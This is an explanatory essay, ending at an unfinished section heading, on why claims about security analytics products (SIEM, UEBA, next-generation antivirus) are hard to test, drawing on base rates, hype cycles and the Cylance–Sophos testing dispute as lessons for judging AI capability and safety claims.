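# Lessons from hype in security analytics for judging claims about AI capability and safety

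## What security products claim and why buyers struggle to check it

Security analytics is software that searches the records of an organisation's computers for signs of an attack. Since the early 2000s, vendors have repeatedly sold it under new names, usually promising to catch attacks that older products missed. Buyers could rarely check that promise. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers now make public claims about what their systems can do and what harmful things they will not do. People reading those claims are often in the same position as companies choosing security software, because the seller holds most of the evidence and ordinary use of the product provides little more.

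The main users of these products work in a security operations centre (SOC), which watches an organisation's systems for attacks and investigates alerts. Computers, firewalls and applications keep logs of events such as logins and file downloads. Security information and event management (SIEM) software collects logs from many systems and raises an alert when events across them match a rule, such as fifty failed logins to an account followed by a successful one from a new country. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that a SIEM is not a "set and forget" tool, because skilled staff must choose the logs, write the rules and keep adjusting both.

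User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) learns what is normal for each user or machine and flags departures from it, such as a payroll clerk's account starting to copy engineering drawings at night.

Next-generation antivirus runs on endpoints, which are individual machines such as laptops and servers. Older antivirus compares each file with a list of signatures, which are patterns that analysts have extracted from known malicious files. Vendors say next-generation products detect malicious files with machine learning, in which a program learns from many harmful and harmless examples and then estimates whether a new file is harmful. This appeals to buyers because it could catch zero-day files, which are malicious files that defenders have never seen and so have no signature for.

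The newest products use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A security copilot gives an analyst summaries, explanations or suggested steps, and the analyst decides what to do. An AI SOC agent investigates or closes alerts with little human input.

### Four numbers that describe a detector

A detector examines items (events, files, commands) and raises an alert on some of them. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of real threats that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real threats, and the base rate is the share of all examined items that are real threats.

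*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the first two as conditional probabilities. With I for an intrusion and A for an alert, recall is P(A|I), the chance of an alert given an intrusion, and the false positive rate is P(A|¬I), the chance of an alert given no intrusion. Precision is P(I|A), the chance of an intrusion given an alert. Bayes' theorem connects them:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

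A company's systems might produce 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious. A detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would look excellent in marketing material. It would flag 99 of the 100 malicious events, but also 1% of the other 9,999,900, which makes 99,999 false alerts. Only 99 of the 100,098 alerts would be real, a precision of about 0.1%, so an analyst would open roughly a thousand alerts to find each malicious event.

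Better recall cannot rescue this detector, since catching the hundredth attack adds one true alert to the pile. A lower false positive rate can. With recall held at 99%, the figures run as follows:

| False positive rate | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 | 50% |

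*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) brought the argument into computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. Cutting recall to 70% lowers precision only to 58%, but raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, at which point, Axelsson wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Research on operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

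Axelsson then compared published detector results with the 1-in-100,000 target. Several missed it by a factor of ten to a thousand. Detectors that flagged unusual behaviour, as UEBA does, fell furthest short, while the best signature-based system came close. These conclusions rest on assumed figures that Axelsson called subjective, and he added that proving detectors cannot meet the standard would take as much work as proving that they can. The result also depends on what one counts, because an intruder who stays for weeks generates many events and a detector may need to catch only one.

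Still, base rates continued to surprise people who build detectors. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model for spotting attackers who use the legitimate tools already on a machine, so that their commands resemble an administrator's. The model produced far more false positives than the researchers had expected, and they later traced the excess to the base rate. They advised accepting the false positives and having analysts sift them, since a stricter model would miss real attacks. That advice is in tension with Axelsson's worry about people who stop listening to alarms, and which is right depends on how many alerts a particular SOC can investigate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear understanding of what a "low" false alarm rate means.

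### Why using a product teaches the buyer so little

A buyer can measure a product's precision within weeks, because analysts investigate its alerts and find out how many are harmless. Recall is much harder to measure, because it requires a count of all the real attacks, including those the product missed. A missed attack produces no alert to investigate, so to the SOC it looks the same as no attack.

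The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an organisation that feeds its SIEM data from only 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, which manage accounts and logins. The SIEM can't detect activity on the other two. The agency also warns that security teams may come to rely on a platform's alerts, in which case nobody checks for activity that the platform doesn't flag.

A product is also nearly always correct when it raises no alert, whatever its quality. In the example of 10 million events, a product that never raised an alert would have an accuracy (the share of all events it judges correctly) of about 99.999%. The detector with 99% recall would have a lower accuracy, about 99%. Axelsson showed more generally that when intrusions are rare, the probability that no alarm means no intrusion stays close to 1 regardless of recall.

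Waiting longer doesn't help much either, because serious attacks on any one organisation are rare. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 similar companies would suffer a serious attack in a given year, and that a good product stops 90% of such attacks. Then 995 of 1,000 companies with the good product have a quiet year, as do 950 of 1,000 with a useless one. A manager looking back on a quiet year has almost no way to tell which product the company bought, and intruders who steal data unnoticed make the difference even harder to see. Some misses surface later, when criminals demand a ransom or offer the data for sale, but the buyer then learns of only one failure and still doesn't know how many attacks the product stopped.

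Herley (2016), a researcher at Microsoft, pointed out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure. A single break-in would therefore refute the claim "This product is enough to keep you safe". The claim "You cannot be safe without this product" is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observable result would count against it, because a company that does without the product and suffers nothing may simply have been lucky. The security writer Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, highlighted Herley's further argument that security advice can only "ratchet upward", because each new attack, real or speculative, is a reason to add a countermeasure and no observation is a reason to remove one.

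Herley's argument applies to absolute claims but not to claims about rates. Someone could test a claim about rates by comparing break-ins at a thousand companies that have the product with break-ins at a thousand similar companies that lack it, but no single buyer can run that comparison.

### Gartner's hype cycle

Buyers who cannot measure a product rely on what other people say about it. In *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2022) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States complained that in practice this means vendors' own claims and market reports. Gartner, an analyst firm that advises companies on technology purchases, publishes many of those reports. Its best-known chart is the hype cycle, a curve it introduced in 1995 to show how expectations of a new technology rise, fall and recover.

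Linden and Fenn (2003) describe five phases of a technology's hype cycle in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*. First, a "technology trigger", such as a breakthrough or a public demonstration, attracts attention before usable products exist. Publicity then grows until it reaches a "peak of inflated expectations". Early products disappoint, and interest falls during the "trough of disillusionment". Second- and third-generation products improve on them during the "slope of enlightenment". The last phase, the "plateau of productivity", begins when roughly 30% of the intended users have adopted the technology. Gartner still offers hype cycle charts to clients to help them separate hype from commercial promise.

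Gartner's hype cycle is plausible, but there is little evidence that technologies follow it. In their 2003 report, Linden and Fenn expected most technologies to pass "inevitably" through enthusiasm and disillusionment, but they also listed many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies skip the peak and the trough, "phoenix" technologies repeat the cycle, "ghost" technologies are on hold, and others go extinct before reaching the plateau. Almost any history fits one of these descriptions. Gartner's analysts also place each technology on the curve by consensus, and they can move it backwards. Kay (2018), in *Trendspotting in the 2018 Gartner Hype Cycle for Threat-Facing Technologies*, a blog post for the security vendor ExtraHop, noted that SIEM had slipped back that year from the plateau to the slope.

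Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 energy technologies through Gartner's hype cycle reports from 2003 to 2009. For three of them, including tidal power and solar panels, they compared Gartner's curve with counts of news articles and search requests. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and urged the company to base it on an explicit mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found results that did not fit Gartner's reports.

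Some evidence does support the hype cycle. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 technologies as showing that most pass through all five stages. But that study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen, 2020), calculated its indices from Gartner's hype cycles for 2008 to 2017, so it is a weak independent check on the analysts' placements. *Modeling Hype*, a conference paper, calls the empirical evidence "mixed". In its preliminary simulations, expectations, media attention and technical progress affect one another and produce an overshoot, a slump and a recovery. The pattern can therefore arise from ordinary causes, though a simulation can't show how often it does. A category's place on the curve shows a buyer how analysts rate its hype and maturity, but not the recall of any product in it.

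### The parts of a testable claim

No outcome can disprove a slogan like "Stops unknown threats." If an attack gets through, the vendor can reply that it was a different kind of threat, that the buyer chose the wrong settings, or that the product recorded the attack and so in some sense caught it. A testable claim rules out these replies by specifying six things in advance.

| Part | What "stops unknown threats" leaves open |
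|---|---|
| System and version | Which product, which release, which settings? |
| Task | Does "stops" mean blocking a file before it runs, or raising an alert afterwards? |
| Test set | Unknown to whom, and since when? Which harmless items must the product leave alone? |
| Comparison | Better than which existing product, or than none? |
| Measure | Recall, false positive rate, precision, or something else? |
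| Refuting result | What outcome would make the vendor withdraw the claim? |

The slogan could be made testable along these lines, with invented numbers. An outside laboratory writes 1,000 malicious program files after version 4.2 is released. On default settings, version 4.2 blocks at least 950 of them before they run, wrongly blocks at most 10 of 100,000 harmless files from office computers, and blocks more of the malicious files than an up-to-date signature-based antivirus does. If it misses any of these three results, the claim is false.

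Test results depend heavily on the date of the malicious files. Axelsson reviewed an evaluation that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which detection rates "fell sharply" for attacks that were new to the detectors. A vendor that tests on last year's files mainly measures how well its product detects attacks that were already known.

The large number of harmless files is needed to show that a false positive rate is low. If a product makes no mistakes on 1,000 harmless items, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10 million events a day would produce about 30,000 false alerts.

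Precision alone would be a poor measure here because it depends on the share of malicious files in the test set. In the collection that Bridges and colleagues assembled, 2,554 of 3,536 files, or 72%, were malicious. That is a sensible way to get many trials of detection, but malicious files are far rarer in ordinary use. The imaginary detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 99.6% on this collection, compared with 0.1% on the 10 million events. A buyer who knows the recall and the false positive rate can calculate the precision to expect in their own organization, given an estimate of the base rate. That estimate is uncertain because, as *A Survey on Security Metrics* points out, it may have to include attacks that nobody knows about.

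Even the results of a well-designed test go out of date. Axelsson observed that once a detector is on the market, its signatures cannot stay secret, and capable intruders will vary their methods to evade it. Learned detectors have the same problem, because attackers can buy the product and try files against it until one gets through. Test reports should therefore give the date of the test alongside the product's version number.

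## SIEM and user behaviour analytics: similar promises under successive names

SIEM began in the late 1990s, when companies' intrusion detection systems raised more alarms than their staff could read and vendors offered software to sort through them. Anton Chuvakin, who joined one of those vendors in January 2002, recalls in *20 Years of SIEM* (2022) that the products went by at least five abbreviations. Two of them, SIM (security information management) and SEM (security event management), prevailed, and Gartner then combined them into SIEM.

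### How a correlation rule works

A correlation rule links events that mean little on their own. One failed login is routine, and so is a large download. Twenty failed logins to an account, then a successful one, then a large download may mean that someone has guessed a password and is taking data. With invented thresholds, a SIEM would handle that sequence as follows:

1. The login server and the file server send their logs to the SIEM.
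2. The SIEM splits each line of text into fields, such as the time, the account, the action and the number of bytes.
3. It sorts events into shared categories. One maker's server may write "logon failure" and another's only a numeric code, but the SIEM files both under "authentication failure".
4. It counts failures for each account. After 20 failures within ten minutes, it looks for a successful login to the same account in the next five minutes, and then for a download of more than 1 gigabyte within an hour.
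5. If all three conditions hold in that order, it raises one alert that lists the events behind it.

Suppose a clerk's account has 24 failed logins between 02:10 and 02:14, a successful login at 02:15 and a 3-gigabyte download at 02:40, when the alert appears. An attacker who tries one password every minute, or a single common password on each of a thousand accounts, never reaches the threshold. But an employee back from holiday can set off the alert if their phone keeps submitting an old password before they log in correctly and a large project folder starts to download. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also produces more false alerts of this kind.

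The rule also depends on every step before it. If the file server stops sending logs, or a software update renames the byte-count field, the third condition cannot be met. The SIEM still lists the rule as active, so the lack of alerts looks like a sign that nothing is wrong.

### The promise of rules that work on any device

The earliest rules skipped the third step. *Security Correlation Then and Now*, a 2019 essay by Chuvakin republished on Security Boulevard, describes rules from 1999 that did little more than count one attribute, such as 50 repeats of a message from one maker's firewall. An attacker could evade them with a small change in behaviour. Each kind of firewall also needed its own version of a rule, so vendors shipped many hundreds of rules, which customers had to tune or switch off.

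Around 2003 vendors introduced shared event categories. These let an analyst write a rule that matched several "exploit" events followed by a "remote access" event on the same machine, whichever products had recorded them. "Write it once, was the promise," according to Chuvakin. A company would be able to replace its firewall and keep its rules, and a few dozen good rules would replace hundreds. Chuvakin spent part of those years sorting device codes into categories, and later worked on Common Event Expression, an attempt to give the industry one vocabulary for logs.

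By the end of 2019, most new rules Chuvakin saw were again matching exact text in raw logs, as in the 1990s. He asked colleagues across the industry why. Some said that products with poor categories had won the market for other reasons, such as how much data they could hold, and that younger analysts had never used anything else. Others blamed the fashion for threat hunting, in which analysts search for specific traces of attacks they have heard about. A third group thought that short-staffed teams preferred narrow rules because they could no longer tolerate false positives. A fourth thought that data and threats had become too varied to categorise.

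Chuvakin found these explanations partly right but settled on a harsher one, that the shared categories had "never actually worked". They lagged behind new software, differed between vendors and accumulated errors, and nobody could test them effectively against current threats. For example, the category "authentication failure" might miss a new type of event from a Windows update, failed logins to SAP business software, or events misfiled under "other authentication". In the password example, any of these gaps could keep the count below 20. Analysts wrote crude rules that matched exact text because they trusted those rules.

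This is one practitioner's judgement, based on experience and an informal poll, not a count of how often categorised rules failed. Chuvakin had spent years building and promoting the method, which makes his admission more credible. He also has a commercial interest, because Google sells a SIEM and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, has listed him as a member of Google's Office of the CISO (chief information security officer). His evidence would also fit a milder conclusion, that the categories handled common events from common devices but failed too often for anyone to stake a job on them.

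In his 2022 retrospective, Chuvakin compared the complaints of 2002 with current ones. By 1999, vendors had promised to collect the data and give customers insights, but more than 20 years later he still heard customers say that "it just collects data". His engineers struggled to extract logs from a well-known firewall in 2002, and their successors had the same trouble with cloud services in 2022. Alert overload, which had created the market, was still the main topic of conversation.

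Old complaints can persist despite real progress, since companies now collect logs from many more systems than they did in 2002. But newer surveys support Chuvakin on the main complaint. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that false positives were still the leading operational burden for security teams.

### How much the rules cover

CardinalOps, which sells software for finding and fixing gaps in SIEM rules, has published yearly measurements since 2021. It compares the rules in working SIEMs with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* gives the results for 2025. On average, a SIEM had rules for 21% of the techniques, and for only 4 of the 10 that attackers used most. Of the existing rules, 13% could never fire because of faults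 such as missing log fields. Yet the SIEMs already collected enough data to detect over 90% of the techniques.

Earlier figures come from BetaNews' *Poor SIEM configuration puts enterprises at risk* (2021) and *Enterprise SIEMs fall short on detecting attacks* (2022), eSecurity Planet's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 76 Percent of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* for 2023, and Alger's *Only 19% of MITRE ATT&CK tactics are covered by SIEMs* (2024).

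| CardinalOps report | Techniques with a rule | Rules that cannot fire |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16% | 25% |
| 2022 | 20% | 15% |
| 2023 | 24% | – |
| 2024 | 19% | 18% |
| 2025 | 21% | 13% |

Coverage has stayed near one fifth of MITRE ATT&CK techniques. Small changes from year to year mean little, because the sample and the catalogue of techniques also change. The 2024 report drew on about 3,000 rules, and the 2025 report drew on more than 13,000 from hundreds of SIEMs, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*.

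The share of broken rules is the more reliable measure, because anyone with access to a SIEM can check whether the field a rule needs exists. Coverage is easier to misread as recall, because it counts every technique once, however rarely attackers use it. A SIEM with no rule for 79% of techniques does not necessarily miss 79% of attacks, and another product, such as the antivirus on each laptop, may catch some of those it misses. Full coverage would not be a sensible goal either, because many techniques resemble ordinary administration, and real attacks are so rare that rules for these techniques would mostly raise false alerts. Coverage can also overstate what a SIEM detects because, as BetaNews noted, one technique may need several rules, so a SIEM that counts as covering it may still miss most versions.

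CardinalOps gains from alarming results. Its chief executive, Michael Mumcuoglu, said of the 2025 figures that companies would remain "dangerously exposed" without AI, automation and continuous checks of their rules, which is roughly what CardinalOps sells. But the gap between the data collected and the rules written matches what Chuvakin had heard from customers for two decades. He suspected, in a comment on the 2024 figures in *We Love What's Broken* (2024), that security data lakes (large stores of logs) were making the gap worse.

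No standard independent test was available to check the numbers. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey of how researchers evaluate security tools, found no widely accepted datasets for testing SIEMs. It also found that researchers often had not considered their metrics and test methods systematically. Part of a SIEM's value depends on how well it fits the way a team works, which differs between organisations and is hard to measure.

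Investigations of breaches can show whether the victims' logs contained evidence of the attack. Verizon, the US telecoms company, publishes a yearly report on breaches. According to figures Security Magazine (2010) took from that year's edition, 86% of victims had evidence of the breach in their logs, but most of them did not detect it for months, and outsiders discovered 61% of the breaches.

This is weaker evidence against SIEM than it looks, because investigators who know a breach happened can recognise traces that nobody would have picked out beforehand. The sample also includes only breaches, so it leaves out attacks that were stopped by an early alert.

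In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), the median time to discover a breach that the attackers did not announce themselves was 24 days, a modest improvement on 30 days in the 2023 edition. That figure combines every other route to discovery, including tips from outsiders. Many victims also learn of the break-in from the criminals, since ransomware played a part in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). None of these numbers is the share of breaches that victims found through their own logs, which is what a SIEM buyer would most like to know.

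### How UEBA scores unusual behaviour

A correlation rule works only if someone has thought of the attack beforehand. UEBA vendors offered software that compares behaviour with a learned baseline, so it needs no description of the attack.

Learning the baseline takes time. In Gartner's *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* (Sadowski, Litan and colleagues, 2018), the analysts reported that some vendors needed at least 30 days of data, and sometimes 90, to establish a norm. Suppose that over this period a payroll clerk downloads an average of 200 megabytes a day, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 50. One day the clerk downloads 450 megabytes. The deviation is

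(450 − 200) ÷ 50 = 5 standard deviations.

The software may then compare the clerk with a peer group, such as the rest of the payroll team. If the others average 400 megabytes that day because it is the end of the tax year, the clerk no longer looks unusual. If they average 200, and the clerk has also logged in at 3 a.m. and opened an engineering server for the first time, the clerk looks more suspicious. Products usually combine these signs into a risk score from 0 to 100, so analysts can start with the highest-scoring people and machines instead of working through alerts one by one.

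A high score shows that the behaviour is rare for that person, and an analyst still has to find out why. People change jobs, meet deadlines and replace laptops, so days with extreme download volumes are far more common than a bell curve implies. Under a bell curve, a day five standard deviations above average would come about once in 3.5 million days. Large organisations also produce alerts by coincidence. If a product tracks 20 behaviours for each of 10,000 employees, and each behaviour has a 1-in-10,000 chance of looking extreme on a given day, the product will flag about 20 behaviours a day with no attacker present.

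An attack can also look normal. Sadowski and colleagues warned that if a user is already misbehaving when profiling starts, the software learns the misbehaviour as part of the baseline. They considered profiling and machine learning "still not sufficiently proven" for detecting suspicious behaviour among privileged users, developers and knowledgeable insiders. System administrators, for example, are hard to profile because their work is irregular, and misuse of their accounts can do the most damage. Gartner's clients reported that a UEBA project took three to six months to deliver results, whereas many vendors claimed it would be running within days.

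### Why nobody can count the unknown threats

The technical literature had described most of these difficulties before the term UEBA existed. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors while so few organisations relied on them. They argued that machine learning is best at recognising things that resemble its training examples, whereas finding a new attack requires recognising something that doesn't resemble them. Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in most other uses of machine learning, because an analyst must investigate every false alert, while a shop loses little by recommending the wrong book.

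Sommer and Paxson thought evaluating a detector was at least as hard as building it. Real network traffic contains private information, so organisations rarely share it, and simulated traffic lacks its variety. They did not reject machine learning, but advised researchers to choose a narrow, well-defined threat and to work out why a detector succeeds or fails, instead of reporting only its score.

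A recent experiment shows how much the design of a test can matter. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, re-ran common methods on a popular set of simulated network traffic from 2017. Earlier researchers had usually shuffled the records at random and used 70% or 80% for training and the rest for testing. But a single attack generates thousands of nearly identical records, so a random split puts some of them on each side, and the detector is tested on attacks it has already seen. Under such a split, the best detectors had an F1 score of 0.997. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and 1 is perfect.)

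Campos then kept each attack campaign whole, training on all but one and testing on the one left out. The best F1 score fell to 0.596, with a recall of 47%. Part of that fall came from faulty data. On a version of the same traffic with corrected labels and records, the best score on the same test was 0.949, with a recall of 91%. Quoting only the fall to 0.596 would therefore also mislead. Detectors trained on the 2017 traffic did worse on a similar set from 2018, where their recall ranged from 24% to 68% depending on the method.

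These detectors learned from labelled attacks, which UEBA mostly does not use. Campos cites an earlier study by Verkerken and colleagues of four methods that also learn without them. Those four methods, too, performed well within one dataset but did worse on the other.

Researchers can count the attacks in a simulated dataset, but nobody knows how many "unknown threats" are in a customer's network, so a vendor that claims to find them can't measure its recall. Suppose its product uncovers eight intrusions in a year that nothing else had noticed. Its recall was 80% if there were ten such intrusions and 2% if there were 400, but the vendor would have the same eight success stories in either case.

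Known failures don't disprove the vendor's claim either, because the vendor can blame a short baseline period, missing data or an intruder who was there before the system began learning. Gartner's analysts described all three as real difficulties, but if the vendor can choose among them after a failure, its claim is unfalsifiable.

Sadowski and colleagues at Gartner advised buyers to choose a tool for how well it met requirements they had written down at the start, not for its "novel and interesting insights" during a trial. A buyer can go further and stage attacks that the vendor hasn't seen. For example, testers could take over 20 staff accounts, copy design files at night, and count how many of the 20 the product flagged. That share is the product's recall for one kind of attack, and it could show that the vendor's claim is wrong.

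### From UBA to UEBA to a feature of SIEM

This software was first called user behaviour analytics (UBA). It became UEBA, with the "E" standing for "entity", when the profiles were extended from people to computers, applications, network traffic and data stores. By April 2018, when Sadowski and colleagues published their guide, Gartner placed UEBA just past its "peak of inflated expectations". Gartner expected spending on stand-alone products to grow from $50 million in 2015 to $352 million in 2020. The same guide forecast that by 2021 UEBA would "cease to exist as a stand-alone market", and that by 2022 its core techniques would be part of 80% of products for detecting threats and ranking incidents.

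SIEM and UEBA were already merging. In 2017 every SIEM vendor that Gartner classed as a "Leader" or "Visionary", its two highest categories for vision, offered some form of behaviour analytics. RSA bought the UEBA company Fortscale, VMware bought E8 Security, and two of the best-known specialists, Exabeam and Securonix, had added enough functions for Gartner to assess them as SIEM vendors. The guide listed eight representative stand-alone products and 57 vendors that had built UEBA features into other products.

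Gartner was right about the direction. In TechTarget's *SIEM isn't dead, its place in the SOC is just evolving*, Andrew Braunberg of the analyst firm Omdia lists UEBA among the standard parts of a "next-generation" SIEM. The SIEM vendor Graylog's *2026 State of SIEM Report* (2026) recommends risk scores for users and machines to reduce alert fatigue, and treats them as an ordinary SIEM function. It is harder to establish whether the last separate product had gone by 2021, and the answer depends partly on definition. Gartner counted a product as part of the UEBA market only if customers could buy it separately, so a vendor could leave that market by changing how it sold its product, without changing the product itself. The forecast was about how UEBA would be sold, and its success doesn't show whether UEBA catches intruders.

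Renaming a product category makes it harder for buyers to connect new products with the record of earlier ones that did the same job. Detectors of unusual behaviour already had a poor record on false alarms in 2000, when Axelsson found that they fell furthest short of the target. A company shopping for UEBA in 2016 found a young market with its own rankings and few published failures. Analyst firms contribute to this, usually without meaning to, because a new category needs a new report, which compares the products in that category with one another and leaves out older products that did similar work.

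UEBA did have features that the detectors Axelsson reviewed lacked, namely peer groups, data about employees' roles and risk scores that combine several anomalies. Some products that adopted the UEBA label later fitted it less well. Sadowski and colleagues noted that some vendors with UEBA "as a feature" still relied on basic analytics, and that talk of "artificial intelligence" made products hard for buyers to evaluate. One defence is to describe what a product does without naming its category, for example "learns each user's usual downloads and flags large departures", and then ask how well earlier products did the same thing.

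### "SIEM is dead"

SIEM itself has been through the same process. For years, vendors have declared it dead, first to promote extended detection and response (XDR), which combines data from endpoints, networks and other sources, then security data lakes, and now AI SOC agents. Other vendors keep the name and add "next-generation". Palo Alto Networks advertises Cortex XSIAM as a break with the past that "fundamentally reimagines the SOC", but in the same advertisement it promotes the product's place among the leaders in a 2026 assessment of SIEMs by the research firm IDC.

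Raffael Marty, a long-time writer on security data, argues in *SIEM Is Not Dead. It Just Stopped Moving Fast Enough* (2026) that calling SIEM obsolete "makes for good marketing" but is not a serious thesis. The new vendors promise fewer alerts, better detection, faster investigations, cheaper storage and simpler operations. SIEM vendors had already promised all of these. Marty thinks the new vendors exist because established ones left real problems unsolved, including high prices and default rules that raise too many alerts, and he expects SIEMs to absorb the best of what the new vendors offer.

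Marty is most sceptical of products whose main selling point is a quieter SOC. If a product cuts 1,000 alerts a day to 200, the customer notices the relief at once. If three of the 800 missing alerts were real attacks, nobody may notice for months. As Marty puts it, the product may have turned "visible false positives into invisible false negatives". Customers can easily confirm an advertised 80% cut in alerts, but the cut is little evidence of how well the product detects attacks unless someone also checks a sample of the alerts it suppressed.

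The case for SIEM is stronger than the slogans suggest. Daniel Kennedy, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, told TechTarget that SIEM is still the tool SOCs most often name as important. He also said the leading vendors have changed completely over the past 10 to 15 years, which suggests that customers abandoned particular products but kept the idea of collecting and comparing security data in one place. The original problem also persists. In an S&P Global study, 45% of alerts went unreviewed, largely because teams were short of staff.

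But wide use is only partial evidence that SIEMs detect attacks well. John Pescatore of the SANS Institute estimated for the same article that about 40% of organisations with a SIEM use it to produce reports that regulations require. Another 40% use it for basic matching of known attack patterns, and only 20% use it to detect complex new attacks. Even a SIEM that never catches an intruder can satisfy an auditor and keep old logs that help a company reconstruct a breach.

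UEBA's absorption into SIEM can also be explained in two ways. UEBA may have proved so useful that it became a standard feature, as spell-checking did in word processors. Or too few customers may have been willing to pay for it alone. In 2018 stand-alone UEBA appealed mainly to very large organisations, partly because it was expensive to buy and run. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know how many customers leave the feature switched on and how many attacks it finds that the rules miss. Bundling makes even the first number harder to learn, because customers who get UEBA as part of a SIEM no longer decide each year whether it is worth paying for.

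## Next-generation antivirus: the Cylance dispute and what government tests measured

UEBA vendors could never measure their products' recall, because nobody can count the unknown intruders in a company's network. Claims about antivirus are easier to check, because a laboratory can collect or write a thousand malicious files, run a product against them and count how many it blocks. Several laboratories tested next-generation antivirus this way between 2015 and 2023. The detection rates they measured for new malicious files ranged from 28% to nearly 100%, mostly because they chose the files and set up the products differently.

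### How each kind of product judges a file

A signature-based product first computes a file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and looks it up in a list of hashes of known malicious files. Changing a single byte produces a different hash, so the product also searches for known fragments of malicious code. A match is strong evidence that a file is malicious, so false alarms are rare. But attackers can get around both checks by packing a program, which means compressing or encrypting it and adding code that unpacks it when it runs. The packed program does the same harm, but its hash and most of its visible code are new.

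A trained classifier doesn't need a match. The best-known product of this kind was CylancePROTECT, made by the Californian company Cylance. Cylance (2016) described roughly these steps:

1. Before a file runs, the software extracts a very large number of features from it, such as which system functions it calls and whether parts of it are compressed.
2. A model trained on many harmless and malicious files weighs these features and gives the file a score.
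3. The product labels the worst files "unsafe" and doubtful ones "abnormal". The customer decides whether to block both.

New ransomware still has to find a victim's documents and encrypt them, so its features resemble those of older ransomware even if the two share no code. A classifier could therefore catch a file that nobody had seen before.

Flagging files because they resemble malware also causes mistakes. In a test by the German laboratory AV-TEST, Cylance's product flagged 28 of about 1.3 million harmless files, an excellent rate that is close to Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000. When Cylance examined the 28 files, it found that their makers had packed or disguised them, mostly with the same tools malware writers use. The model had evidently learned to treat packing as a sign of malware.

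### What Cylance advertised

Cylance (2014) said at launch that its product would make even "unknown future attacks useless". A year later, Cylance (2015) listed malware, spyware, ransomware and other attacks and said the product "stops it cold before it ever starts". Fortune (2015) reported that the chief executive, Stuart McClure, toured the United States inviting audiences to bring their own malware and a rival antivirus product.

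The trade publication SC Magazine repeated Cylance's figure of a "typical 99 percent catch rate, even including zero-days". Its reviewers had watched Cylance's staff run the product on 100 files uploaded that day to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files with dozens of antivirus engines. The product caught 99, and the remaining file was damaged. The reviewers named the product a "Best Buy", but they did not mention any harmless files or rival products in the demonstration.

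Cylance's most precise figure, 99.7%, came from AV-TEST's public round of December 2015. AV-TEST used 140 new malicious files from live websites and 14,658 widespread ones from the previous four weeks. The product stopped 97.9% of the new files. Cylance reached 99.7% by leaving out 4,626 "potentially unwanted" programs, which it argued were not clearly malicious. With those included, the rate across both sets is 99.1%. Either figure is impressive, since the model dated from September 2015 and had not been trained on these files. But the test covered common malware, so it could not confirm Cylance's advertised protection from everything.

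### The quarrel with Sophos

In Cylance's live demonstrations, its product scored almost perfectly while rivals did badly. In 2016 the British antivirus company Sophos said that one of its customers had asked to see the Sophos product's settings at a Las Vegas show and found that Cylance had switched off important default protections. Sophos said its product won once the defaults were restored. It also said other vendors had reported the same trick, including demonstrations that left only hash lookups running. A product running only hash lookups will miss nearly every repacked file, even if its other protections are good.

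This is one competitor's account of another. In *Sophos Yet So Far*, Cylance's chief scientist, Permeh (2016), replied, "We don't game tests and never will", but did not address the settings. Another Cylance executive, Chad Skipper, said the product had stopped 99.7% of malicious files, all but 12 of 3,700. iTnews' *Sophos and Cylance in public fight over cheating* pointed out that Cylance had not published the full test criteria. Sophos had posted a video of its own comparison, then withdrawn it after Cylance pressured the reseller that supplied the licence.

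Vendors have skewed comparisons for decades. SecurityWeek's *Sophos Blasts Cylance's Competitive Testing Methods* recalls a satirical guide from 1993 that listed 26 ways to do it, such as timing a fast rival on a disk full of viruses so that it has to stop to report each one. The industry's standards body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), objected to the method Sophos described. According to Sophos' *Independent testing isn't perfect but it still helps make security products better* (2017), AMTSO rejected "turning off product capabilities" in comparisons of how products perform in real use.

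### The 48 samples

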